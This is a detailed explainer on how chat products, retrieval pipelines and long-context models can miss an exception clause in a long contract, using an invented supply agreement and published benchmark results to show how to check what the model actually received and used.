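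Copilot also shows why an advertised maximum is weak evidence. Microsoft announced that by December 2025 Copilot in Word would be able to reference documents of up to 1.5 million words or 3,000 pages. In *Copilot in Word*, a March thread on Microsoft's support forum, Dennis (2026) reported that Copilot no longer read to the end of a document of about 65,000 words, roughly 4% of the advertised maximum, and gave no warning. When Dennis asked, Copilot replied that Word had truncated the text to meet a size limit. Another user had trouble getting Copilot past the first half of a document of under 200 pages. A Microsoft moderator answered that the published maximum was a general guideline and did not guarantee that Word would send the whole document. The announcement concerned documents that a user refers to, and the open document may have a separate limit. Microsoft may also have fixed the problem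 since.

Unique's *Upload & Chat* (2026), the guide to a chat product for businesses, suggests telling customers that the assistant has to consult every selected file for every reply. It also explains that the model typically gets only the best-matching sections of a large file, up to about 40% of the model's input capacity, and that the user "does not know if only part of the file is seen". The assistant can consult a file without the model receiving all of it because, in this product, consulting a file normally means searching it.

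### When the conversation gets long

A clause that reached the model for the first question may be gone by the twentieth, because the context window has to hold the conversation as well as the file. On paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude summarizes earlier messages when the window is nearly full, though Anthropic says the full history remains available for Claude to refer to. According to AI Toolbox, ChatGPT usually drops the oldest messages without notice and sometimes ends the chat with a message about its maximum length. ChatGPT has no gauge of how full the window is. AI Toolbox has an interest in pointing this out, because its own extension includes one.

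For contract review, a summary can be more dangerous than a deletion because it can keep a rule and omit the exception, while a model may detect that a whole contract is missing. Suppose the customer spends an afternoon asking about delivery dates, and the software then condenses the conversation into a page that includes "liability capped at one year's fees". Nobody has mentioned data breaches yet, so there was no obvious reason to keep the exception in Schedule 6. If Claude doesn't go back to the full history, it will answer the next question from the summary.

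Anthropic's help pages don't specify whether the software also condenses attached files when it condenses the messages, or keeps them whole. The user can't tell from the screen, which still shows the full conversation. An easy precaution is to ask an important question in a new conversation, with the file attached again.

### When an agent opens the file

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools, such as a search function, a page reader or a Python program. It may start with little more than the file's name. It requests a search or a range of pages, the software puts the result in the active context, and the model selects what to open next. How much of the contract reaches the model therefore depends on the searches it runs and the pages it opens.

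GC AI, a product for company lawyers, handles documents of up to 2,500 pages this way, reading the relevant sections on demand. When asked about a clause on page 45, for example, the model can look up the definitions it needs. OpenAI has moved toward this approach with ChatGPT Work, which the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as an agent for longer tasks that works across apps and files.

An agent that reads only parts of a file can still find text that a fixed cutoff would exclude. Dennis reopened the truncated document in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app and asked for the chapter containing a line from near the end. The app listed six steps, including searching for the phrase and opening the file, and found the passage. But Dennis supplied the words to search for, which the customer can't do because they don't know whether an exception exists. An agent that searches for "liability",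 opens clause 14.2 and finds a clear answer has little reason to continue to page 201, where Schedule 6 begins. A more thorough agent would keep looking, but the product guides don't give figures for how often agents do so.

Some products now split a task among several agents. GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT, for example, has been able to do this in parallel since October, and users can open each completed task to see what the agent did. If one agent reads the schedules and another writes the answer, the second may have only the first one's report of Schedule 6 in its active context, not the schedule itself.

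### Reading the record

Developers and people who run evaluations can usually log what the software sent to the model. The log is the best evidence that a clause reached the model, but reading it takes some care.

Where the software sends document text directly, you can check the final request, which produced the answer, for a distinctive phrase from Schedule 6, such as "Clause 14.2 shall not apply". The upload log and earlier requests aren't enough, because the software may have cut or condensed the text afterwards. If the phrase is there, it helps to read the whole clause to check that conversion kept the "not" and any footnotes. If it isn't, you can try a second phrase, since conversion can also split words or change punctuation.

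Where the software searches the file, the record lists the chunks it returned. A file name beside a chunk shows only that some part of the file came back, so checking for a clause means reading the text of each chunk. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *File Search pricing (retreive the docs info)*, quotes a default maximum of 20 chunks for OpenAI's search tool. At the default chunk size, that is about 5% of the agreement's 375 or so chunks. Depending on how many are overlapping neighbours, 20 chunks contain between 8,400 and 16,000 tokens of different text, or 6–11% of the agreement. The defaults may have changed, and ChatGPT may not use them, but they show that an answer can cite a contract by name when the search returned only a small part of it. The check also requires comparing the chunks with the final request, because a later step can discard some of them.

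For an agent, the record is a series of tool calls and their results. The log below is invented:

| Step | What the agent requested | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "limitation of liability" | Short extracts from pages 3, 88 and 91 |
| 2 | Open pages 86–95 | All ten pages |
| 3 | Search for "data breach" | Short extracts from pages 12 and 140, and a note that there are more results |
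| 4 | Open pages 138–204 | Pages 138–160, and a note that the output was too long |

The results show that the agent didn't receive the start of Schedule 6, even though it requested page 201. It received 33 full pages out of 230, or 14% of the agreement, plus a few extracts. Page numbers can also mislead, because the number printed on a page often differs from its position in the PDF. Anthropic advises users to give Claude the number shown in the PDF viewer, and anyone reading a log should check which of the two the tool uses.

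The record is worth saving separately from the conversation. OpenAI says that shared chats from Codex, its programming agent, leave out the tool calls, so a colleague who receives the link can read the agent's conclusion but can't check which pages it opened.

### What to do without a record

Ordinary users rarely have a full log, but they can arrange the upload so that they have less need for one. It helps to know the document's length in tokens, because page counts are an unreliable guide. OpenAI's guide equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages, or 640 tokens a page. Anthropic's figure of 200,000 tokens for about 500 pages implies 400 a page, but its guidance for developers puts the text of a PDF page at 1,500 to 3,000. Pasting the text into OpenAI's online Tokenizer gives a much better estimate, though the count may differ somewhat for other companies' models.

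If the customer already suspects that Schedule 6 matters, the surest method is to paste it into the question together with clause 14.2 and the relevant definitions. ChatGPT turns a paste of more than 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens) into an attachment, but choosing "Show in text field" puts the text back in the message.

Saving the schedules as a separate file can also help. If they begin at token 120,000, the customer would upload a main text of 120,000 tokens and schedules of 30,000. Under the published Enterprise rule, each file gets 27,500 tokens in the first round, and the second round covers 58% of what remains, so the model would receive about 96% of the schedules. Schedule 6 starts about 11,000 tokens into the new file, so it would be included if the software takes each file from the beginning. However, the main text would now stop at about token 81,000 instead of 110,000, and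 anything after that would depend on search.

Neither method helps much if the customer doesn't know where an exception might be. In that case, the customer can split the agreement into two files of 75,000 tokens, each well under the 110,000-token limit, and upload them to separate conversations. Both files should include clause 14.2 and the definitions. The customer can then ask in each conversation whether anything in the file changes or removes the cap for a data breach. The conversation with Schedule 6 will contain both the rule and the exception.

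This is safer than summarizing each part and then combining the summaries, which OpenAI's guide and the Microsoft moderator both suggest. A summary of the schedules written without clause 14.2 in view may leave out the one sentence that matters. But going through the agreement in pieces takes more work when the window is small. AI Toolbox quotes OpenAI's estimate of about 40 pages of input for instant models on the Plus plan, so the agreement would need at least six conversations.

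## Checking whether the search missed an exception

When a product searches a contract instead of giving the model all of it, the search usually finds the clause that seems to answer the question, but exceptions to that clause are harder to find. A clause that caps liability resembles a question about capped liability, but the sentence that lifts the cap may not contain the word "liability".

### How the search picks its passages

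The software starts by cutting the contract into chunks. Raini, Kennedy and colleagues, in *The RAG Report*, a 2024 study from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, settled on chunks of 3,500 characters that overlap by 700. The invented supply agreement has about 600,000 characters, so those settings would produce about 214 chunks.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents what the text is about. When the customer asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector too, and the software compares the two:

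cosine similarity = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, usually because the texts are about similar things. This is how the search can match a question containing "capped" to a clause that only contains "shall not exceed".

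Many systems also run a keyword search, which looks for the question's actual words and gives rare ones more weight. In BM25, the usual formula, a word found in 4 of the 214 chunks counts about three times as much as a word found in 60 of them. A common way to merge the two lists uses only each chunk's position in them:

combined score = 1 ÷ (60 + vector rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + keyword rank)

The software passes the highest-scoring chunks, often ten or twenty, to the model. Some systems first rescore a longer list with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each chunk together. For example, *Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 40 passages and kept the reranker's top ten.

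### A search that returns clause 14.2 and not Schedule 6

The customer asks, "Is the supplier's liability for the breach capped?" Clause 14.2 limits "the Supplier's total liability", so it ranks high in both searches. The exception in Schedule 6 reads, "Clause 14.2 shall not apply to a Data Breach." The only useful word it shares with the question is "breach", which appears throughout the contract because lawyers use it for any failure to perform. The sentence is also only 45 characters, or 1.3% of its chunk. The rest of the chunk covers encryption, audits and staff training, and a single vector represents all of it.

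With invented ranks, the result might look like this:

| Passage | Vector rank | Keyword rank | Combined score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 14.2 (the cap) | 1 | 2 | 0.0325 | 1 |
| Insurance clause | 9 | 14 | 0.0280 | 10 |
| Schedule 6 (the exception) | 31 | 18 | 0.0238 | 17 |
| Definition of "Data Breach" | 44 | 12 | 0.0235 | 19 |

If the software passes on ten chunks, the model gets the cap and a clause about insurance, but neither the exception nor the definition. It answers, "Yes, at one year's fees (clause 14.2)." No error message appears, because the search worked as designed. A limit of 20 would have included both missing passages, but the model would have received twice as much text.

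Ten chunks of 3,500 characters cover at most 35,000 characters, or 5.8% of the agreement. That can be enough, because the whole answer may need only three short passages. But the "yes" is also a claim about the other 94%, which the model never received.

### Why exceptions rank low

Schedule 6 is harder to find because it refers to the rule it changes by number instead of repeating it, and the customer's question doesn't contain that number. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a test out of such passages. In their example, someone asks who gets their costs back if an officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The answer is in a passage stating that costs incurred by the police are reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Only paragraph 4(1) mentions fault, so the passage with the answer looks irrelevant until someone reads the two together.

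Definitions cause a similar problem. Whether the exception applies depends on how the agreement defines "Data Breach", and that definition may be one of forty in an alphabetical list. The vector for that chunk represents many unrelated terms.

A cut between chunks can also hide an exception. Suppose the drafter had written "The following shall not apply to a Data Breach:" and then a long list, with clause 14.2 near the end. If the chunk ends before the list reaches 14.2, the words "shall not apply" and the clause number land in different chunks. An overlap of 700 characters fixes this only if the list is short. *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) found that only 7.7% of an ordinary splitter's cuts in India's code of criminal procedure, and 2.8% in the EU's data protection regulation, fell at the start or end of a section.

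Reading exceptions is also hard. According to *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), the paper on ContractNLI, an older test on non-disclosure agreements, says exceptions and negation made the task difficult. "Clause 14.2 shall apply" and "Clause 14.2 shall not apply" differ by one word, which may barely change a vector built from 3,500 characters.

### The chance of complete evidence

The customer's question needs at least three passages: the cap, the exception and the definition of "Data Breach". If the search finds each of them 90% of the time, and the three results are independent, then it finds all three

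0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or 73% of the time. A question that needs five passages would get them all 59% of the time. To have a 90% chance of all three, the search would have to find each one about 96.5% of the time.

The 27% failure rate includes the 10% of searches that miss the cap itself. In those searches, the model has a reason to notice that something is wrong. In the other 17% (0.9 × 0.19), the search returns the cap without the exception, the definition or both. These are the more dangerous cases because the gap is hard to notice.

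The 73% figure assumes that the three misses are independent, which is probably false. A badly scanned contract or a vague question makes every passage harder to find, so misses can coincide. If all three always happened together, the model would get all the passages 90% of the time. Misses can also coincide less often than they would by chance, because the search has only ten places and one passage may push another out. If no two misses ever coincided, the figure would be 70%, so 73% is close to the worst possible result when each passage is found 90% of the time.

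The equal 90% rate is the more doubtful assumption. A search might find the cap 98% of the time, the definition 85% and the exception 60%. It would then find a passage 81% of the time on average, but all three only 50% of the time if finding each one is independent of finding the others. A test of a search tool should therefore count the questions for which the tool found every necessary passage, as well as the individual passages it found.

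### What Addleshaw Goddard measured in 2024

Raini and colleagues were building software to extract standard clauses from contracts during company acquisitions. They tested it on CUAD, a public collection of 510 contracts with the clauses marked by type. The models they used are now long out of date, but they were unusually open about their settings, and people still quote their headline result, a rise in accuracy from 74% to 95%.

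The search was first tested on its own. The basic version used a plain question, such as "What is the Effective Date of this agreement?", for both the vector and the keyword search. The improved version had a prepared query for each type of clause, using a typical example of the clause for the vector search and a weighted list of keywords for the keyword search. On the 167 contracts with 20 or more chunks, the improved version raised the share of marked clauses that appeared in the top ten chunks from 73% to 95%. The share rose from 81% to 95% for liability caps and from 27% to 91% for exclusivity clauses.

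A customer's unexpected question is closer to the basic version, since nobody has prepared a query for it. Raini and colleagues acknowledge that their method would be harder to use in a chat tool.

The rise from 74% to 95% comes from a separate experiment on complete answers, with nine types of clause and contracts of 40 to 60 chunks. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of extracted clauses that were right) with recall (the share of the right clauses that the model extracted):

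F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Several things changed between the two figures. Adding the changes one at a time gives this:

| Set-up | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole contract, GPT-4-Turbo, first answer | 0.74 |
| The same, after a follow-up prompt | 0.87 |
| Ten retrieved chunks instead of the whole contract | 0.91 |
| GPT-4-32K instead of GPT-4-Turbo | 0.92 |
| Keywords to watch for added to the prompt | 0.95 |

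In this order, 13 of the 21 points came from the follow-up prompt, in which the model was accused of missing something, and four came from replacing the whole contract with search results. Search helped more on first answers alone, raising the score from 0.74 to 0.81. Even so, citing the full rise from 74% to 95% as the benefit of retrieval overstates it, because most of the gain came from other changes.

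The study is also weak evidence about exceptions. A clause counted as found if the answer returned at least 75% of its text, so an answer could leave out an exception in the last sentence of a liability clause and still count as correct. The firm didn't test whether a search for a cap also returned an exception from another part of the contract. The study's contracts were also only about a quarter as long as the supply agreement, so ten chunks made up a much larger share of each.

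### A test built from exceptions and definitions

*COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Fujitsu Research of India presented at the EACL conference, represents the links between a contract's clauses directly, in a graph. Each clause is a point, and each labelled arrow is a relation between two clauses. An EXCEPTIONS arrow links a carve-out to the general rule it modifies, and a DEFINES arrow links a definition to a clause that uses the term. The other labels are for clauses that complement, depend on, conflict with or follow one another. In the supply agreement, an EXCEPTIONS arrow would join Schedule 6 to clause 14.2, and a DEFINES arrow would join the meaning of "Data Breach" to Schedule 6.

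To build the graphs, GPT-4o broke each clause down into who must or may do what, to what, and when. The system then grouped related clauses and drew the arrows. A human reviewer who checked the graphs of ten contracts judged 91.4% of the relations correct.

The researchers used the most tangled groups of clauses to generate a test called ACE. In each of its 4,700 scenarios, drawn from 633 contracts, a model has to decide whether some conduct complies with the clauses, violates them or falls outside them. The scenarios are meant to mislead, so some violations come with a reasonable-sounding excuse and some compliant conduct looks careless. A legal expert checked 50 scenarios and agreed with the label on 46.

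Five small open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, scored from 34.5% to 56.8%. A model that answered "compliant" every time would also score 34.5%, because that was the right answer for 380 of the 1,100 test scenarios. After training on other ACE scenarios, the five models scored from 73.9% to 78.9%.

Part of that gain may come from the models learning how ACE scenarios are put together. On ContractNLI, which other researchers built, the best of the five models improved only from 62.5% to 64.2%, and one got worse. The models are also far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, although the paper describes them as state of the art. Their low starting scores are therefore poor evidence of how ChatGPT or Claude would perform.

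For someone checking a search, the main limitation is that ACE gives the model the relevant clauses. *COMPACT* leaves finding them in the contract as an open problem. Even with those clauses provided, the trained models made errors on more than a fifth of the scenarios. The graph does suggest a way to find related clauses, since software that had one could retrieve clause 14.2 and then follow the arrow to Schedule 6.

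### Cutting at clause boundaries

The easiest remedy is to split the contract at its own section breaks. *StrucChunk* keeps each section whole where it can and starts each chunk with its location in the document, such as "Chapter II > Article 6". On 776 questions about contracts and privacy policies, the top eight chunks contained 48.2% of the relevant text, compared with 23.6% for an ordinary splitter.

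The new chunks were longer, which accounts for most of the apparent doubling. The precision figures imply that eight of them held about as much text as 32 ordinary chunks, which contained 43.6% of the relevant text. For the same amount of reading, the gain was therefore closer to five percentage points than 25. Merger agreements were by far the hardest documents. Even with the new method, the top eight chunks contained only 17% of the relevant text.

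*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the average chunk size the same. The study searched Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and scored results from 0 to 1 on how much of the evidence the top ten covered and how high it ranked. Splitting documents at section boundaries raised the score by 0.041 on Wikipedia and 0.019 on the papers. Adding the section's headings to each chunk raised it by about another 0.01. Headings borrowed from other documents didn't help, so the benefit came from what the headings meant. The effects were small but appeared in both collections.

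Headings could matter more for Schedule 6. If its chunk began "Schedule 6 > Data protection > Liability", it would contain the word missing from the exception. Adding headings takes almost no effort when the contract has usable ones.

The ranking is similar for legislation. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared 21 search methods on 525 questions. Searching by section or subsection did best, and fixed-size chunks were among the worst. Even the best method's top ten results included only 47% of the necessary sections. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) tested three ways of adding the surrounding text to chunks afterwards, and none could make up for a poor initial choice of chunk size.

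### Adding context to each chunk

A model can also write a short introduction to each chunk before the software indexes it. For Schedule 6, a good one would be "This passage removes the cap on the supplier's liability in clause 14.2 for data breaches." The chunk would then match the customer's question almost word for word.

Anthropic proposed this method in 2024. According to Jalocha and Michelsen's summary, Anthropic's own tests found that it reduced the rate at which the top 20 results missed relevant text by 35%, or by 49% with keyword search added and 67% with a reranker as well. Later comparisons have been less favourable. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that fixed-size chunks with written introductions did worse than chunks cut at section boundaries with no introduction. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* and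 found that this one rarely beat plain chunks. But they measured whether the search found the right document in a large collection, which a customer with only one contract doesn't need it to do.

Jalocha and Michelsen's test is the closest to the Schedule 6 problem. They used Danish and Polish legal texts and filtered out questions that a search without added context could answer. With model-written introductions, the right passage reached the top ten for at most 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The introductions therefore recovered many passages that the search would otherwise have missed, but more than four in ten were still missing. Jalocha and Michelsen attribute the failures more to the model that wrote the introductions than to the search. Even when the right passage reached the top ten, the passage it referred to often ranked above it, much as clause 14.2 would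 rank above Schedule 6.

The cost of writing the introductions depends on how the software does it. The model has to be given the whole contract with every chunk. For a 150,000-token contract split into 214 chunks, that would be about 32 million tokens, though the cost falls if the provider stores the contract between calls and charges less for rereading it. Caspari and colleagues estimated a cost of $9.60 to $14.73 for 10,000 documents with a cheap open model.

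A related technique, late chunking, runs the whole document through the embedding model before cutting it, so that each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text. It may work poorly on a single contract. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that late chunking usually improved searches across many documents but worsened searches for a passage within one book, by 4% to 53% on average depending on the embedding model. They suspect that it makes all the chunks of a document look alike.

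Rerankers are another common addition with mixed results. One improved nearly every method that Kuehlkamp and colleagues tried. But *StrucChunk* cites an earlier legal test in which a general-purpose reranker cut the share of relevant text in the top 64 results from 61% to 48%.

### Following cross-references

Software can find references such as "Section 3.2" by their pattern and link the passages. *ContraVis* (2026), a tool for finding contradictions in contracts, does this and also links paragraphs whose vectors are very similar.

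Clause 14.2 doesn't mention Schedule 6, so software that retrieves the clause and looks up whatever it refers to won't find the schedule. It has to look for every passage that mentions clause 14.2. Another way is to copy a summary of the rule into the exception's chunk in advance, so that the chunk for Schedule 6 includes some words about liability. StrucChunk does this with 200-character summaries. It improved results by 2.3% on questions about Thai financial law whose answers contained cross-references. The improvement may be small because so little fits into 200 characters.

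Hany and colleagues tested a fuller version on agreements for loans, investment funds and company sales. Their employer, Syntheia, sells the index they used. They compared two search methods to giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 all the documents, and another model judged the answers against a reference. Vector search with a reranker did as well as the full documents on 16 of 18 questions and worse on the other two, which both involved provisions that drew on several cross-referenced clauses. The other method, in which a model chose sections from an index of each section's summary, defined terms and cross-references, did as well as the full documents on all 18.

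That is promising, but no losses in 18 questions is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 18%. A tie can also mean that both answers were equally wrong, and when one of the researchers audited 15 verdicts from one run, two looked mistaken. The savings were also modest because the model had to read the index first. The method cost 25% less than using the full documents, which took 1.6 times as many tokens.

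### Searching more than once

A second search can find an exception that the first one missed, but it adds almost nothing if it is nearly identical to the first. After finding clause 14.2, a model could search for "14.2", then "unlimited liability", then "data breach". The wording of each search matters a great deal. For Addleshaw Goddard's exclusivity clauses, a better query raised the share found from 27% to 91%. If one search finds the exception 60% of the time and a differently worded one finds it in half of the remaining cases, together they find it 80% of the time.

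Some systems search again automatically while the model is writing. *CA-RAG* (2026) compared two of them, Self-RAG and FLARE, on drafting legal documents. Both made the text more coherent locally but still left out obligations that depended on other parts of the document, such as rules on transferring data abroad. The tests used a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. A stronger one might choose better searches, but it too may stop searching once it has clause 14.2. A fixed instruction to search for exceptions to every rule it finds would avoid relying on the model to detect that something is missing. Each extra search adds time and text, though usually much less than reading the whole contract.

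### Reading the whole file

Giving the model the entire agreement removes the need for a search, so the model can't miss Schedule 6 in any of the ways described so far. It may still fail to use the schedule, even though it has the text.

In 2024, giving the model the whole document was a poor choice, as the scores of 0.87 against 0.91 in Addleshaw Goddard's tests suggest. By 2026, Hany and colleagues were using it as the standard to match, and their best vector search never beat it on the 18 questions. Their six documents totaled about 163,000 tokens, close to the length of the supply agreement, while the search gave the model about 9,400 tokens per question.

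The difference in price is smaller than you would expect from those numbers, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. Hany and colleagues calculate that rereading the whole file is cheaper than searching when the file is less than about ten times the length of the retrieved text. Here the limit would be 94,000 tokens, so searching is still cheaper for the 150,000-token agreement. In one of their runs, whole-file answers cost about 13 cents each and answers from search about 4 cents. That nine-cent difference is too small to matter to a customer with £7 million at stake, though it is worth saving for a company with millions of questions.

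### Looking for the exception by hand

The customer can also do the most useful search without AI, by opening the agreement and searching for "14.2" with the find command. This takes about a minute and finds every passage that mentions the clause by number, including Schedule 6. Searching for the defined terms in those passages then leads to their definitions.

Some exceptions, such as "Nothing in this Agreement limits liability for a Data Breach", don't mention the clause they change, so it helps to search for "liability", "limit", "unlimited", "notwithstanding" and "nothing in this" too. A search for "14.2" will also miss references to "clause 14" or "the preceding clause", and any text on a page that is only an image. If a search finds something the answer didn't mention, the customer can paste it into the conversation next to clause 14.2 and ask again.

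## Checking whether the model used a clause it was given

A model may overlook Schedule 6 even when the customer sends it the whole supply agreement, which fits easily into a million-token context window.

This is mostly right, because if the model has the full text, neither a cutoff nor a search can leave out the schedule. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested this with 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. Given all the necessary articles and 20 others, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. Given only the ten best passages from a search of 609 articles, they scored 60%, 48% and 44%. The comparison favours the full text because the researchers made sure it included the right articles, but a customer with a single contract can also make sure the model gets the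 right document.

Models have also become much better at finding things in long texts. MRCR, a widely used test, hides several requests in the same format, each with its reply, in a long text. The model then has to reproduce the reply to a particular request, as *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains. In spring 2026, with eight such requests in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. By September, OpenAI was reporting 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, and 100% on texts half as long. The supply agreement is shorter still, at 150,000 tokens.

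Tasks that require following links between items are harder. On GraphWalks, where the model traces connections through a very long list, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Agentpedia, a website about AI models.

But in these tests the model is told what to look for, whereas the customer's question mentions neither Schedule 6 nor an exception. A model can therefore have the schedule in its active context and still answer from clause 14.2 alone.

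### Why a model can have a clause and not use it

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each step, it scores every earlier token for how well it matches what the step needs, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Suppose one important token in Schedule 6 scores 10 and every other token scores 0. In a 4,000-token extract, the important token gets 85% of the weight. In the full agreement it gets 13%, although its score is the same. Similar passages also reduce its weight. If the short extract contained five more tokens that scored 9, the important token's share would fall from 85% to 33%. These figures only illustrate why length and similar wording can both be a problem. Real models combine many of these calculations, and training can make the right token's score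 stand out far more.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) popularized the finding that models at the time were worse at using information from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end. That weakness has largely disappeared, since a model that scores 100% on MRCR can't have it, at least on that test. Schedule 6 also starts 87% of the way through the agreement, closer to the end than to the middle. However, Banerjee and colleagues cite *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) as evidence that accuracy falls in longer inputs even when the model finds the right information.

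Competing passages are a bigger concern in a contract, where the insurance, indemnity and termination clauses may all discuss liability. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the right passage in the input and added others. Passages a search picked as similar to the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the researchers added more passages.

A third cause is that the question shares little wording with the clause. A model can then miss the clause even when it has the whole file, just as a search can. The NoLiMa test, short for "no literal matching", consists of such cases. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question and the sentence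 share no useful words.

Small models do badly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On more ordinary questions, both models' scores fell only about ten points over the same range.

The best models do far better. Banerjee and colleagues extended NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters (the supply agreement has about 600,000) and asked models to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one version, the text contained a main fact about a character and, elsewhere, a second fact that connected it to the question. GPT-5 cited the main fact 95.1% of the time and the second 98.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash cited both more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact only 64.6% of the time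 and the second 21.4%.

Sonnet's result resembles a review that finds clause 14.2 but leaves out Schedule 6. However, the second fact was common knowledge, so Sonnet could have reached the right answer without using the line that stated it, whereas a model can't know about an exception without reading it.

The last cause is a model's tendency to assume the usual term. In *Generative Gap Filling*, the models' accuracy on hidden clauses fell from 93.6% to 59.8% when the clause reversed the usual default. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each one the hidden clause went against a default. On two of the five, they all chose the same wrong option. In another experiment, most of the models' wrong answers used a prominent price from elsewhere in the contract instead of the figure in the hidden clause. The £2 million in clause 14.2 could mislead a model in the same way.

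These models answered without seeing the clauses, so the results show their default answers, not how well they read a clause. The results do suggest what a model will answer if a clause it was given has no effect on its answer. They also suggest that asking a second model is a weak check, because both may default to the same ordinary term.

Expectations can also affect models that do have the text. Banerjee and colleagues changed the second fact so that it contradicted common knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered most questions correctly but gave the right citation less often, while the performance of GPT-4.1 and the Sonnet models fell more sharply. The open model GLM-5.2 was barely affected, giving both the right answer and the right citation 73% of the time before the change and 70% after.

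### How often models miss clauses in contracts

In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models the full text of 102 contracts from CUAD, the collection that Addleshaw Goddard also used. The longest contract had 301,000 characters, about half the length of the supply agreement. For each of 41 types of clause, the model had to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". For about 30% of the 4,128 questions, the contract contained a relevant clause.

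When the contract contained a relevant clause, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered "no related clause" 1.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.5% and GPT-4.1 7.1%. The highest rate was 30.6%, for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B. Gemma 3 4B never made this mistake, but its F1 score was only 0.188, compared with 0.644 for GPT-4.1 mini, which scored highest. Gemma 3 4B probably returned some text for almost every question, whether or not the contract had a relevant clause.

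Five of the Qwen3 models could answer either directly or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning lowered the rate of false "no related clause" answers for all five, in one case from 24.8% to 11.0%. But it also lowered the F1 score for four of them, so those four made more mistakes of other kinds.

Schedule 6 belongs to one of the hardest categories, "uncapped liability", which includes terms that lift a cap for one kind of breach. Liu and colleagues broke down the results by category for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B, and both models scored close to zero on uncapped liability. An answer counted as correct only if it included the whole passage the annotators had marked, so some of these failures may have been partial answers. Still, the models did far better on common terms such as governing law, where GPT-4.1 mini's F1 score was around 0.9.

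These models are now several generations old. Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, tested somewhat newer ones on all 510 CUAD contracts, again giving them the full text. The first two columns of figures below are their results. The last two are calculated from those results and the share of questions that had a clause to find, which is about 32%, inferred from the study's accuracy figures.

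| Model | Missed a clause that was there | Reported a clause that wasn't there | "No such clause" answers that were wrong | "Clause found" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 3% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 6% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 8% | 17% |

GPT-5.2 missed more clauses in Yadav and Gurugubelli's test than GPT-4.1 did in *ContractEval*, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Yadav and Gurugubelli asked for all 41 types of clause in one prompt, which is probably harder than answering one question at a time. A customer with one important question may get a better answer by asking it separately.

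The study also reports that the models got the content wrong for about half of the clauses they did find, and for about 70% of those involving numbers. The researchers attribute the errors on numbers to expectations about typical values, but they didn't test this directly. The figures probably overstate the problem. An AI judge compared each answer with the annotators' extract without seeing the contract, and marked the answer wrong if either contained an exception that the other lacked. If a model had correctly added Schedule 6 to its account of clause 14.2, but the annotators had marked only clause 14.2, the judge would have marked the answer wrong.

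Yadav and Gurugubelli also had several copies of a smaller model challenge and defend its first answers. This reduced the number of invented clauses from 524 to 287, but the share of real clauses it missed fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%, and content errors fell only from 642 to 641. Asking a model to double-check its work may therefore do little to find a missed exception.

In the other contract benchmark, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted the errors themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote parts of contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI to introduce five kinds of flaw:

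- ambiguous wording
- missing text
- terms used inconsistently
- broken structure or cross-references
- direct contradictions

Each kind had two versions, one that conflicted with another part of the contract and one that conflicted with the law. This produced more than 7,500 altered contracts. A Gemini model filtered out weak examples, and three language-technology researchers checked a quarter of the rest and accepted 98.6% of those. The researchers weren't lawyers, though a legal expert had approved the categories.

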